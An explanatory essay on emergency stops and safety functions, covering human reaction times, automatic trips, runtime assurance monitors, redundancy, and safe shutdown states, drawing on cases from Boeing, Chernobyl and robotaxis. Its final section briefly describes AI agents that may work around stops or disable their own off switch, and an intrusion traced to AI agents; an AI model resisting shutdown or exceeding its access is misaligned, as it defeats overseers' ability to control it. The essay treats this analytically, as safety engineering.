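Chemical and oil companies often count an alarm and the operator who responds to it as one of the protections against a major accident. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, treats the chain of sensor, alarm, operator and the equipment the operator controls as a single safety function. If the company claims that the chain reduces the risk by a factor of up to ten, the alarm needs closer management than an ordinary one, including more training, testing and documentation. If the company claims a larger reduction, the chain counts as a safety instrumented system, the same category as an automatic stop, and IEC 61511 applies to it.

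A larger reduction in risk is hard to achieve with a person in the chain. Suppose that the sensor and alarm fail 2% of the time, the valve another 2%, and the operator 10%. The chain then works in 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.90, or about 86%, of emergencies. Because it fails in the other 14%, it reduces the risk by a factor of only about seven. Perfect equipment would raise this factor to ten, and any further improvement would have to come from the operator.

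The operator also needs enough time. Akintoye and Harrow cite the 2007 edition of EEMUA's alarm guide, under which an alarm counts as a safety layer only if it gives the operator at least 20 to 30 minutes. They simulated three faults in a distillation unit: an overheating compressor, rising pressure in the column and a falling liquid level at its base. In each case the time from the alarm to the danger point was well below that minimum. Operators might still have caught some of these faults, but the plant's designers could not rely on them to do so.

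The rules differ in what they measure as well as in length.

| Rule | Minimum time | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| ONR | About 30 minutes | Time from the alert until the plant may depend on operators |
| WENRA | 30 minutes | Time from the initiating event; earlier actions need justification |
| International Atomic Energy Agency | 30 minutes in the control room, 60 elsewhere | Example values, which each reactor's designers must justify |
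| EEMUA alarm guide (2007) | 20–30 minutes | Operator response to a safety alarm |
| ANSI/ANS-58.8 | 1 minute per manipulation | Added to the time for indication and diagnosis |

Regulators have also approved shorter times for particular actions. The 2008 industry proposal lists several that American operators must complete in less than 15 minutes, such as switching off the reactor coolant pumps in certain accidents. The regulator examined each of these exceptions individually.

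### Drivers and pilots

Cars and aircraft leave far less time than a reactor. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang et al., 2019) combined 129 studies in which a car drives itself and then signals the driver to take over. Drivers took a little under three seconds on average to do so. They took longer when they were holding a phone or looking away from the road, and less time when the situation was urgent.

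Designers who plan only for the typical driver overlook the slow ones, who matter most for safety. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control at 70 miles per hour when there was no emergency. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers who were watching the road and 6.1 seconds for those who were reading, but individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. At that speed a car travels about 190 metres in 6.1 seconds and about 800 metres in 26. Drivers would probably take over faster in an emergency, so these times do not show how long they would take to avoid a crash.

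In *"Take Over!"* (2013), Christian Gold and colleagues warned drivers either five or seven seconds before they reached an obstacle. Drivers given five seconds reacted sooner but generally handled the takeover less well. A study that measures only how quickly drivers touch the wheel or brake can therefore make a poor response look like a good one.

A mistaken assumption about reaction times contributed to two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. The aircraft's MCAS software could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail, and in both crashes a single faulty sensor triggered it repeatedly. Boeing had assumed, in line with official guidance, that pilots would recognise an unwanted movement and correct it promptly, so it gave the failure a less severe hazard rating.

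The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined this assumption in a safety recommendation report in September 2019. Boeing had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator by triggering only the nose-down movement. It had not simulated the faulty sensor, which in the real flights also set off a stall warning and alerts about airspeed and altitude. The NTSB found that the crews in the two crashes, and on an earlier flight with the same fault, did not respond as Boeing had assumed. It recommended that safety assessments consider all the alerts a failure could produce. The simulator tests at Salem also left out part of the failure that operators would have faced.

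A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that the guidance for the Boeing 737 MAX assumed pilots would respond within four seconds, but that one Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. One activation of MCAS could move the aircraft's tail by 2.5 degrees in a little over nine seconds. A pilot who reacted after four seconds would interrupt the movement less than halfway through, but after ten seconds it would already be complete.

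### Stops that people do not use

All these times apply only if the person acts. On the escalator in Massachusetts, the button was within reach and nobody needed permission to press it. Perez reports that the man fell shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, at Davis station in Somerville, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Two riders tugged at him briefly and then left. About twenty minutes passed before anyone called for help. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and the man died ten days later.

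Indifference does not fully explain the delay, since the two riders who pulled at him had noticed he was in trouble and tried to help. They may not have seen the button, or may not have thought of stopping the machine to free him. Perez also cites a study that found at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. Still, a safety case that allowed five seconds for someone to press the button would have underestimated the delay by more than twenty minutes.

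Trained professionals also often don't stop when the rules require it. Airlines require pilots to abandon a landing and climb away, a manoeuvre called a go-around, if the approach is unstable at a set height, for example because the aircraft is too fast or too high. The Flight Safety Foundation's 2017 report on go-arounds found that crews do so in only about 3% of unstable approaches. In the rest, they continue to land, nearly always without an accident.

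A designer who assumed that every unstable approach would end in a go-around would have been wrong about 97% of the time. This doesn't mean that pilots would ignore 97% of real emergencies, since many unstable approaches are only slightly outside the limits and a go-around has dangers of its own. But each safe landing after an unstable approach makes the go-around rule seem less necessary, and the crew has to decide during one of the busiest parts of the flight.

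### The case against counting on a human stop

Engineers' reluctance to credit fast human responses rests on an argument that applies well beyond power plants.

1. A stop counts as protection against a harm only if it reliably takes full effect before the harm occurs.
2. A human stop is reliable only if there is enough time for nearly everyone who might be on duty to complete it, under the conditions they would really face.
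3. In some systems the harm arrives sooner than that.
4. In those systems, a human stop cannot count as protection against that harm.

If *T* is the time from fault to harm, *d* the delay before the first detectable sign and *m* the time the machine needs to halt, the person has *T* − *d* − *m* to act. For example, if a machine causes harm 20 seconds after a fault, the fault takes 3 seconds to show and the machine takes 5 seconds to halt, the person has 12 seconds. That would have been long enough for the typical driver in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment, but not for the slowest.

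The conclusion follows from the premises, so any dispute must be about whether they hold in a given case. The first premise fits sudden harm better than damage that builds up, because a safety case could reasonably count the gradual damage that a late stop prevents. The second depends on the task, as the crane driver shows, and on estimates that can be badly wrong in either direction, while the third can be checked by measurement.

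A stop button that works half the time is still worth having. The danger is that designers will assume it nearly always works and leave out other protection, as Boeing did after making a similar assumption about pilots.

People can control a fast system in advance by setting limits. A manager who caps a trading program's orders the day before has hours to think, so the program's speed is no obstacle. This is often the better form of control, but it doesn't refute the argument, because the cap prevents the loss whether or not anyone is watching. It also covers only the dangers the manager foresaw.

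A second reply is that people can act on early warnings. If a pump vibrates for an hour before it fails, the operator has an hour to stop it, and the third premise no longer holds for that failure. But sudden failures give no warning, and early signs are often false alarms. Suppose a vibration precedes every breakdown but also occurs 49 times without one for each breakdown. An operator who stops the pump every time will be right once in 50 stops, and may soon be under pressure to wait. Pilots usually continue unstable approaches, which are also early warnings.

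The third reply is that people can require the machine to run slower, which can give a person enough time to stop it. An automated vehicle that detects an obstacle 150 metres ahead reaches it in just under 5 seconds at 70 miles per hour. At 5 metres per second, about 11 miles per hour, it takes 30 seconds. Even the slowest driver in the simulator would then have had about 4 seconds left to brake. But a vehicle moving at that speed is too slow for most roads. People supervising weapons cannot slow them down when an attacker sets the pace, and people reviewing an AI agent's commands can slow the agent only if it waits for their answer.

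## Stops that work without a person

When harm can happen before anyone is able to react, the stop has to be automatic. The separate device or program that triggers it is usually far simpler than the system it monitors. The software that drives a car may have millions of lines of code, while a device that checks whether the car can still brake in time needs little more than the car's speed, the distance to the obstacle and a formula. Engineers can test such a device much more thoroughly than the driving software, and they don't have to repeat all the tests whenever the driving software changes.

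### Watchdogs and power-loss trips

A watchdog timer is among the simplest automatic stops. It counts down and, at zero, restarts the computer or cuts power to the machine. A working program resets the count at regular intervals, so the timer runs out only if the program freezes. The length of the countdown adds to the response time.

A simple watchdog timer doesn't catch a program that keeps resetting the timer while sending faulty commands. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) lists two complementary checks. One detects a missing "heartbeat", the regular signal that a component is running, and the other rejects data outside a reasonable range, such as an altitude of minus 5,000 feet.

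In a process plant, engineers normally design the safety instrumented system to trip when it loses power. An electric current keeps compressed air flowing to the main valve, the air holds the valve open against a spring, and the spring shuts the valve if either the current or the air fails. The valve therefore shuts whether the cause is a cut cable, a failed computer or a command to stop.

A stop that acts when it loses power also shuts down the plant during an ordinary power cut. Where acting by mistake would be dangerous, as with a system that floods a room with fire-fighting gas, designers may instead choose a stop that needs power to act. They then have to supply backup power and monitor the wiring, because a broken circuit would otherwise go unnoticed until a fire.

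### A backup that takes over

Cutting the power works only for machines that are safe without it, and an aircraft in flight is not. Runtime assurance handles such machines by combining a monitor with a backup controller that can steer them out of danger. In its best-known form, the Simplex architecture, a switch passes on the main controller's commands until the monitor detects that they are about to break a safety condition, then gives control to the backup.

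The main controller can be a human pilot, a neural network or any other system too complicated to verify. Hobbs and colleagues stress that the monitor does not depend on how this controller works, so the safety case does not get harder to make as the controller becomes more complex. They add that runtime assurance is no substitute for some confidence in the main controller.

The designer must also decide when the main controller gets control back. If this happens as soon as the danger has passed, control may switch back and forth, which wears out equipment and jolts passengers. A "latched" design avoids this by keeping the backup in control until a further condition is met, such as a person's approval. Designers can instead replace the switch with a filter that changes each command only as much as safety requires, which is smoother but needs more computing.

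A monitor protects only against the dangers it checks for. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that existing monitors for vehicles focus on local dangers, such as collisions and leaving the drivable area. Such a monitor might not stop a van from driving into a restricted zone if each manoeuvre along the way was safe.

### The last moment to switch

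The system has to switch to the backup while the backup can still prevent the harm. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not crashed yet, but no brakes could stop it in time. The monitor must therefore check whether the backup would still succeed if it took over now.

Suppose a car is a distance *d* from a wall and approaches it at a steady speed *v*. Its brakes slow it at a rate *a*, and they take a time *τ* to act after the monitor triggers them. The car covers *v* × *τ* before it starts to slow and *v*²/(2*a*) while braking. The latest switching time is the time it takes to use up the rest of the distance:

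*t* = *d*/*v* − *τ* − *v*/(2*a*).

At 100 metres from the wall and 20 metres per second (about 45 miles per hour), with a half-second delay and braking at 8 metres per second squared, the time available for the decision is 5 − 0.5 − 1.25 = 3.25 seconds. At 30 metres per second it is just under one second, so a 50% increase in speed removes more than two-thirds of that time.

A monitor that checks ten times a second would have to switch at 3.2 seconds, because the next check would come too late. Hobbs and colleagues describe algorithms that work this way. The algorithms calculate where the requested command would take the machine in the next step, and allow the command only if the backup could still rescue the machine from there. For more complicated machines, the monitor simulates the whole rescue, which must end in a safe state, such as standstill for a car or a holding circle for an aircraft.

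The calculated switching time is safe only if its assumptions hold. On a wet road, where the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, the latest switching time in the example falls from 3.25 seconds to 2. A monitor set for a dry road would switch too late, and the car would hit the wall at about 14 metres per second. Designers can allow for this by making the monitor switch earlier, but the backup will then interrupt more drivers who were about to brake anyway.

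### Aircraft that avoid the ground

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) does not act until almost the last moment. According to AFRL, the Air Force laboratory that developed it with Lockheed Martin, the system relies on GPS and a digital map of the terrain. On the F-16 fighter, its only response is to roll the wings level and pull up at five times the force of gravity. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow during this manoeuvre and starts the manoeuvre when that path, plus a buffer, would touch the ground.

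In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues report that the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An instructor in another aircraft radioed the student three times to recover. During the third call, Auto GCAS took over, and the aircraft pulled out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

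The developers had to decide how early an automatic recovery could begin without being a nuisance to pilots. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they felt they had to. The developers concluded that a recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. In a dive as fast as the student's, an aircraft falls about 1,350 feet in that time.

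Preventing collisions ranked third among the design goals, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. The order makes sense because pilots can switch the system off, and one told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead them to do so. If half the pilots disabled a system that could prevent 99% of crashes into the ground, it would prevent only about half of those crashes. Pilots can also interrupt a recovery, or choose smaller buffers for low flying.

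AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated page, credits the system (Auto GCAS) with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. The laboratory attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to crashes in which a pilot flies a controllable aircraft into the ground, and estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these crashes. These figures imply that the system could prevent nearly three-quarters of F-16 deaths. The 98% is the developer's estimate, and a count of rescues alone cannot confirm it because that count omits crashes the system failed to prevent.

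### Rockets that destroy themselves

A rocket that veers off course can endanger people below, so launch safety officers have traditionally tracked each flight and destroyed the rocket by remote command if necessary. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *SpaceX Launch Pioneered Autonomous Termination System* reports that the US military first used a fully automatic version in February 2017, on a Falcon 9. *Autonomous Flight Termination System (AFTS)* (Parker, 2019) explains that a box on the rocket tracks its position with GPS and motion sensors and ends the flight if the rocket breaks a rule that engineers loaded beforehand. People still decide whether the rocket may launch.

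Such a system can go wrong, as it did with Kairos, a small rocket from the Japanese company Space One. *3rd time's the charm?*, a Space.com article, reports that the system destroyed the rocket five seconds into its first flight, in March 2024, because the rocket's speed and thrust were lower than expected. OutRocket's *CSICE Quick Response Satellite* attributes the failure to a wrong prediction of how fast the motor would burn its fuel.

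The third flight, carrying five satellites, ended on 5 March 2026 after 68.8 seconds, at an altitude of 29 kilometres according to Komiya's report for Reuters. This time the trigger was a fault in the safety system itself, according to sorae's *スペースワンが「カイロス」3号機の飛行中断について原因究明結果を報告* (2026). In one of the system's two channels, the controller lost contact with the device that would detonate the first stage's explosives, probably because static electricity had reset the communication software. The system was designed to treat a lost connection as a sign that it might be unable to destroy the rocket later, so it destroyed the rocket while it still could.

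By contrast, Auto GCAS must not act if a component it depends on fails, and the pilot flies on without its protection. The requirements differ because a fighter without Auto GCAS still has a pilot, whereas a rocket that nobody can destroy may fall on people who never agreed to the risk.

When astronauts are on board, destroying the rocket by mistake could kill them. NASA's *Considerations for Using Autonomous Flight Termination Software in Crewed Launch Vehicles* (2024) explains that systems for uncrewed rockets generally give more weight to destroying the rocket when necessary than to avoiding a mistaken destruction, so many single errors can destroy it needlessly. On a crewed rocket, no single fault may cause a mistaken destruction, and the system may also have to delay the explosion while the crew escapes. NASA warns about reusing software from uncrewed rockets because their different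 priority affects even small units of code.

### Missed stops and false stops

Designers can change the balance between missed and false stops by using several channels and choosing how many must signal before the system stops. A channel is a sensor and its electronics, which together can signal for a stop. A one-out-of-one system has a single channel and stops when it signals. A one-out-of-two system stops when either channel signals, and a two-out-of-three system stops when at least two do. Kairos in effect used one-out-of-two, since trouble in a single channel was enough to end the flight.

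Let *p* be the chance that a channel misses an emergency and *q* the chance that it gives a false signal during a normal run. The table uses invented values of 1% for *p* and 2% for *q*. It assumes that the channels fail independently and that a false signal lasts until the end of the run.

| Arrangement | Chance of missing an emergency | Chance of a false stop in a normal run |
|---|---|---|
| One out of one | *p* = 1% | *q* = 2% |
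| One out of two | *p*² = 0.01% | 2*q* − *q*² = 3.96% |
| Two out of three | 3*p*² − 2*p*³ = 0.03% | 3*q*² − 2*q*³ = 0.12% |

Adding a second channel, so that there are two, either of which can trigger a stop, cuts missed stops a hundredfold but nearly doubles false ones. Two-out-of-three voting requires a third set of equipment and misses about three times as many emergencies as this one-out-of-two arrangement, but it causes only about one thirty-third as many false stops. It also lets technicians take one channel out for testing while the other two keep providing protection.

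False stops matter more when emergencies are rare. If one run in 1,000 involves an emergency, the single channel produces about 20 false stops for each real emergency, the one-out-of-two system about 40 and the two-out-of-three system 1.2. A system is worth having only if the harm it prevents in an emergency outweighs these false stops, so with one-out-of-two voting that harm must be at least 40 times as bad as a needless stop. A rocket that could hit a town may well meet that test. A lift door that reopens for no reason delays people by a few seconds, so Hobbs and colleagues would accept many false alarms there to avoid closing the door on a person. Market halts and the relays that protect power lines involve the same trade-off.

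Voting among sensors cannot correct a badly chosen trigger. AIAA's *Autoland System Completes First Emergency Landing of a Civil Aircraft* (2026) reports that an automatic landing system took control of a plane over Colorado after the cabin lost pressure. The system treats pressure loss as a sign that nobody is able to fly, because it can make pilots pass out. The pilots were not incapacitated, according to a discussion on Flightradar24, and they let the system continue while they watched it. Three pressure sensors would all have agreed, because the pressure had fallen, but they could not have shown whether the pilots were conscious.

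### Can the stop be trusted?

An automatic stop is itself a fast autonomous system, so the reasons for distrusting the machine may also apply to the stop. It can misfire, as on the third Kairos flight, and nobody can intervene before it acts. Even a correct stop may be dangerous if it is sudden. Perez notes that needlessly pressing an escalator's stop button can injure the riders.

The stop can also share a fault with the machine it guards. If a car's driving software and its monitor use the same distance sensor, and the sensor reads 100 metres for a wall 60 metres away, both will act too late. Attackers can target the stop itself, as in 2017, when the Triton malware reached the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant. A second monitor that watches the first would have the same weaknesses.

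Engineers have four main replies, and each holds only under certain conditions. One is to keep the stop simple, because a device with few functions has fewer ways to fail and is easier to check. But this is hard when the stop has to fit into a larger machine. Of the 20 sample requirements Hobbs and colleagues give for Auto GCAS, only three describe how to avoid the ground. Most of the others cover when the system must stay inactive, such as during landing or refuelling, and what the pilot can control.

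Another reply is to give the stop its own sensors, power supply and software, so that it is less likely to fail at the same moment as the machine. The channels within a stop also benefit from independence. Suppose that a tenth of the missed signals in the table have a cause that disables every channel at once, such as a design error or a flood. The one-out-of-two system then misses about 0.11% of emergencies instead of 0.01%, and the two-out-of-three system about 0.12%. Adding more channels of the same kind would hardly help, because the shared cause alone accounts for 0.1%. Different makes of sensor would help more, but they cost more to buy and maintain.

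Whole industries can share a fault too. In 2024 NASA found that the US Space Force had approved only one automatic flight termination system, which several kinds of rocket used or planned to use. Sharing one system lets engineers examine it closely, but a mistake they overlook could affect all those rockets.

Testing can uncover some of these faults. Before relying on an automatic termination unit, launch organisations fly it in "shadow" mode, in which it runs on board while the ground-based system remains in charge. Parker mentions eight such flights for NASA's unit, and Space Connect reports four for Rocket Lab's. These are too few to establish a low rate of false stops. A unit that misfired on 31% of flights would still have a 5% chance of completing eight without a misfire, and for four flights the equivalent rate is 53%. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from laboratory tests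 and analysis.

Process plants need repeated tests because a stop may sit unused for years. If a valve develops a hidden fault about once in 50 years and technicians test it every year, a fault goes unnoticed for six months on average. The valve is then out of action about 1% of the time, and testing every three months would reduce that to 0.25%. But tests cover only the conditions that someone thought of. Investigators reproduced the Kairos fault on the ground by applying static electricity to the communication line, so the same test before launch could have revealed it.

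The remaining argument for automatic stops is that they can do only a few things, which limits the harm from a mistake. This argument is strong for Auto GCAS, because a false pull-up causes an unwanted climb that the pilot can interrupt. It is weaker for a rocket, because nobody can undo the main action of its safety system.

### Automated cyber defence

All four replies are harder to defend for programs that protect computer networks. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) describes a scenario at a substation, where a power grid switches lines and changes voltage. A defence program detects what look like malicious commands to the relays that protect the equipment. Within milliseconds it isolates part of the control network, reroutes traffic and blocks suspicious sources. A person would need minutes to approve these actions, by which time the failure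 might have spread.

A car's monitor can calculate the last moment to brake because the physics of braking is well understood. A network has no comparable formula because the time left to act depends on what the attacker does next. Isolation may also be unsafe. Yazdinejad and colleagues warn that it could disrupt neighbouring systems, and it might cut operators off from equipment they need to control. An attacker who learned what triggers isolation could set it off and disconnect a healthy substation without breaking in.

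Most real systems are therefore tightly limited. They follow fixed rules and typically cannot alter the relays' safety logic or operate physical switches without human permission. According to Yazdinejad and colleagues, defences that choose their own responses are still largely conceptual or at an early stage. But AI agents already work alongside human defenders. In July 2026, the AI company Hugging Face used its security team and its own agents to stop an intrusion. Perez notes that Hugging Face did not know the source when it stopped the intrusion, and that OpenAI traced it to OpenAI's own agents four days later. A defence can therefore sometimes stop an attack before anyone knows who the attacker is.

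Yazdinejad and colleagues propose that operators define in advance which actions a defence program may take, which equipment it must never touch and how long its measures may last unless a person renews them. The program would have to ask for permission or switch to a more restricted mode if the time elapsed, its confidence in the diagnosis, the risk or the effect on outsiders crossed a set threshold. The paper gives no values for these thresholds, so each operator would have to work them out.

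When a substation must be isolated within milliseconds, there is no time to wait for permission, so the restricted mode must be able to contain the attack by itself until someone answers. Renewing a time-limited isolation also requires someone to respond. If the isolation expires after ten minutes because nobody renewed it, the program may reconnect a substation that the attacker still controls, but if it continues past the limit, a false alarm could keep a healthy substation cut off for hours. The operator has to decide in advance which of these is worse for each substation.

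## What state a stopped system should be in

A safe state is one in which a system can remain without causing harm. Switching a system off does not always achieve this. For example, a substation that a defence program has disconnected is not in a safe state if a hospital needs its power.

In July 2013, a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil was parked overnight on a slope seven miles uphill from Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. As Perez recounts, the engineer had set too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also relied on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure leaked, the train rolled into the town and derailed, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

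The train had already stopped, so a faster stop would not have helped. It needed a running engine to stay in place, and the firefighters had good reason to switch that engine off. Canadian and American regulators responded with rules on how to secure a parked train.

### Three ways to stop a machine

ISO 13850 (ISO, 2015), the international standard on emergency stops, describes an emergency stop as a function that averts or reduces a danger and that a person starts with a single action, usually by pressing a red button. The function complements guards and other protection. The standard exempts hand-held machines and machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. The European Commission's 2024 guide to EU machinery law gives an example of the second kind, a machine that would become unstable or break up if it stopped faster than usual.

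Pressing the button does not have to cut the power at once. IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories, which Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* summarises. The American standard NFPA 79 uses the same three, according to Control Design's *how machines stop in emergency situations*. The machines in the table are illustrative examples.

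| Category | What the stop does | A machine it suits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts the power at once | A small conveyor belt, which friction halts almost immediately |
| 1 | Brakes the machine under power, then cuts the power | A centrifuge with a heavy drum |
| 2 | Brakes the machine and leaves the power on | A machine tool that must hold its exact position between two cuts |

Cutting the power can be the slowest way to stop a machine. Suppose a category 0 stop cuts the power to a centrifuge, and the drum takes four minutes to coast to a halt. A category 1 stop, which uses the motor to brake the drum before cutting the power, might take 20 seconds. But a category 1 stop depends on the motor and its controls working, so it is a poor choice if the most likely emergency is a fault in those controls.

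wenglor's *Stop Category*, a page from a sensor manufacturer, rules out category 2 for emergencies. With the power on, a control fault could set the machine moving again, which is why the European Commission requires continuous monitoring of such stops. Some parts may still need power after an emergency stop. A crane that lifts scrap iron with an electromagnet would drop its load if it lost all power, so the stop should halt the crane's motors and leave the magnet on. The Commission's guide allows for this, and says that cooling or dust extraction may also have to keep running. It also requires brakes or locks wherever a stopped part could drift dangerously, as the train at Lac-Mégantic did.

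### Why a chemical plant shuts down in sequence

A running chemical plant holds material that is hot, under pressure or partway through a reaction. Pumps, stirrers and cooling water keep this material under control, and a shutdown that switches everything off stops them too.

To shut down a vessel in which two chemicals react and give off heat, operators close the feed but keep the stirrer and cooling running until the remaining material has reacted. They then lower the pressure before switching off the pumps. If the vessel is 40 °C below its limit and the material inside could heat it by 60 °C without cooling, cutting all the power would push the vessel past its limit, even though the feed had stopped.

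A step-by-step shutdown can still be fast where speed matters. Closing the feed valve may take ten seconds and stop the danger from growing, while the remaining steps take hours. The designer therefore needs to know how soon the first step must finish and how long the cooling must last afterwards. If the leftover material takes two hours to react, the backup power for the cooling must last at least two hours.

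Machines must also stop in the right order when an operator panics. Where the order matters, the European Commission's guide calls for controls that ignore commands given out of sequence. US law leaves emergency shutdown to qualified operators, so the person who first sees a leak may not be allowed to start one. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California gave every refinery employee the authority to recommend a shutdown, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit the authority to order one. That is quicker than going through managers, but the employee still has to reach and convince the operator.

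Nuclear reactors need cooling long after they stop. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the three running reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck. Radioactive decay kept heating their fuel, which melted after the tsunami knocked out power to the cooling systems.

### Chernobyl: a stop that first made things worse

The shutdown itself worked at Fukushima, but at Chernobyl it probably helped to destroy the reactor. On 26 April 1986 the staff of Unit 4 were testing whether a turbine running down could briefly power the cooling pumps. At 01:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, which sent the control rods down into the core. *The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7), a 1992 report by the IAEA's safety advisory group, includes a chronology compiled by a Soviet commission.

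| Seconds after the button | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The rods start to move; the test had begun at a power of about 200 megawatts |
| 3 | Power has passed 530 megawatts |
| 9 | A signal indicates rising pressure around the core, a sign that a fuel channel has burst |
| 18 | The rods would have been fully inserted |

The rods were slow because they fitted tightly in water-filled channels, and the water resisted their movement. They also had a design fault. The upper part of each rod absorbed neutrons and so slowed the chain reaction, but the part below it was graphite, which absorbs fewer neutrons than water does. When a rod was fully raised, there was 1.25 metres of water beneath the graphite. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out, and the reaction in the lower part of the core sped up. Engineers call this a "positive scram" (a scram is an emergency shutdown).

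The size of this effect depended on where the rods started. Operators had to keep a reserve of control equivalent to at least 15 rods in the core. Calculations made after the accident put the reserve at about eight rods 70 seconds before the operators pressed the shutdown button. According to research cited by the Soviet commission, a shutdown with a reserve of 30 rods slowed the reaction strongly from the start. With 15, it slowed the reaction only weakly in the first six seconds, and with seven, the rods overall sped the reaction up for the first eight seconds. At Chernobyl, a fuel channel apparently burst about nine seconds after the operators pressed the button.

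The staff could hardly have known how small the reserve was, because the computer that calculated it stood about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes per calculation. They thought the reserve was for keeping the power evenly spread, and did not know that it affected the shutdown.

The advisory group wrote that nobody knows for certain what started the surge, but that a reduced flow of cooling water probably contributed, because extra steam speeds up the reaction in this type of reactor. It judged the rods to be "probably a decisive contributory factor". It also withdrew a claim from its 1986 report that an automatic shutdown, which the operators had blocked, would have saved the reactor. That shutdown would have used the same rods about half a minute earlier, and the group thought it might have destroyed the reactor sooner.

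Engineers had discovered the fault in 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania, but nobody corrected it, apparently because many believed the dangerous conditions would never occur. After the accident, the operators of these reactors fitted rods that left no water column at the bottom and cut the insertion time from 18 seconds to 12. At that speed, the old rods would still have sped up the reaction for about five seconds, so the operators also added 24 fast rods that act in less than 2.5 seconds.

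Testing the shutdown from normal operation would not have revealed the problem. Designers have to check the shutdown from every condition the system can reach, or prevent it from reaching any where the shutdown fails.

### Automated cars and the minimal risk condition

The engineering association SAE International calls the safe state for automated cars a "minimal risk condition". Its standard J3016 defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A car that drives without a human standing by must be able to reach this condition by itself, and may do so by stopping in its lane or pulling over to the side of the road. Some risk remains, since another driver may hit the stationary car.

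On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi braked hard, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and did not detect that she was underneath. The robotaxi then tried to pull over, as it would after a minor crash, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, and the company recalled 950 vehicles to change how the software responded after a collision.

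The car had already stopped, but it moved again to reach a state that its designers considered safer. Pulling over is usually safer because it clears the lane. The error was moving without knowing what the car had hit. A remote supervisor could hardly have prevented the harm, because the car travelled 20 feet at an average of 3.5 miles per hour, which takes about four seconds.

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to much of San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis were supposed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and Waymo reported that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that they could proceed. So many asked at once that the answers came late, and stationary robotaxis blocked junctions until Waymo suspended the service.

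Suppose 20 staff members answer requests from stopped cars, and each request takes one person 30 seconds. Together they can answer 40 a minute. Hardly any car waits long when 30 requests arrive a minute, but at 60 a minute the backlog grows by 20 cars every minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are standing in the road, and the next car to send a request will wait five minutes.

Waiting at a junction where the traffic lights are out is cautious for a single car and barely delays other drivers, provided that traffic can get past and help comes soon. Neither condition holds when hundreds of cars with the same software meet the same problem, so an operator has to assess the safe state for the whole fleet as well as for one car. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they would need less help crossing these junctions. An operator could also limit how many cars may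 wait on one street, or send them to car parks while the roads are still clear.

### Perez's four kinds of stop

Perez classifies stops by what makes them difficult.

| Kind | Typical case | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Escalator | Someone has to notice the danger and press the button |
| Sequenced | Process plant | An abrupt halt can cause the harm it should prevent |
| Networked | Railway | Halting one train affects the others |
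| Agentic | AI agents | Several parties each control a part, and the system may work around the stop |

Railways show what the third kind adds. On current British trains, the passenger alarm applies the brakes only at a platform. Between stations, it alerts the driver, who can stop at once or continue to a platform where people can get out safely. This is sensible, but passengers who don't know the rule may think the alarm has failed. At Holland Park on the London Underground in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled carriage pulled the alarm, saw no response and could not open the doors. About thirteen of them climbed out onto the track.

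Perez accepts that real cases can combine several kinds of difficulty. Many do, so the classification is more useful for sorting difficulties than for sorting machines. An escalator is the model example of a simple stop, but an abrupt halt can throw riders off balance, so some escalators slow gradually when there is no emergency. The train at Lac-Mégantic belonged to a network, but it ran away because of the order in which people had secured it and shut it down. Cruise's car failed at a sequence, and two years later Waymo's fleet failed as a network.

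Agentic systems combine two difficulties that can occur separately. Their activity is spread out, and they may resist being stopped. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that no single button can switch off AI, because powerful systems run on many computers. A computer worm can also run on thousands of machines, but it doesn't resist, while an agent confined to one machine might try to disable its own off switch. Stopping a scattered system requires coordination among the companies that run its parts, and stopping a resistant one requires controls it cannot reach. Perez notes that an AI model acts only through the ordinary software that carries out its requests, so cancelling a password can stop it whatever its goals.

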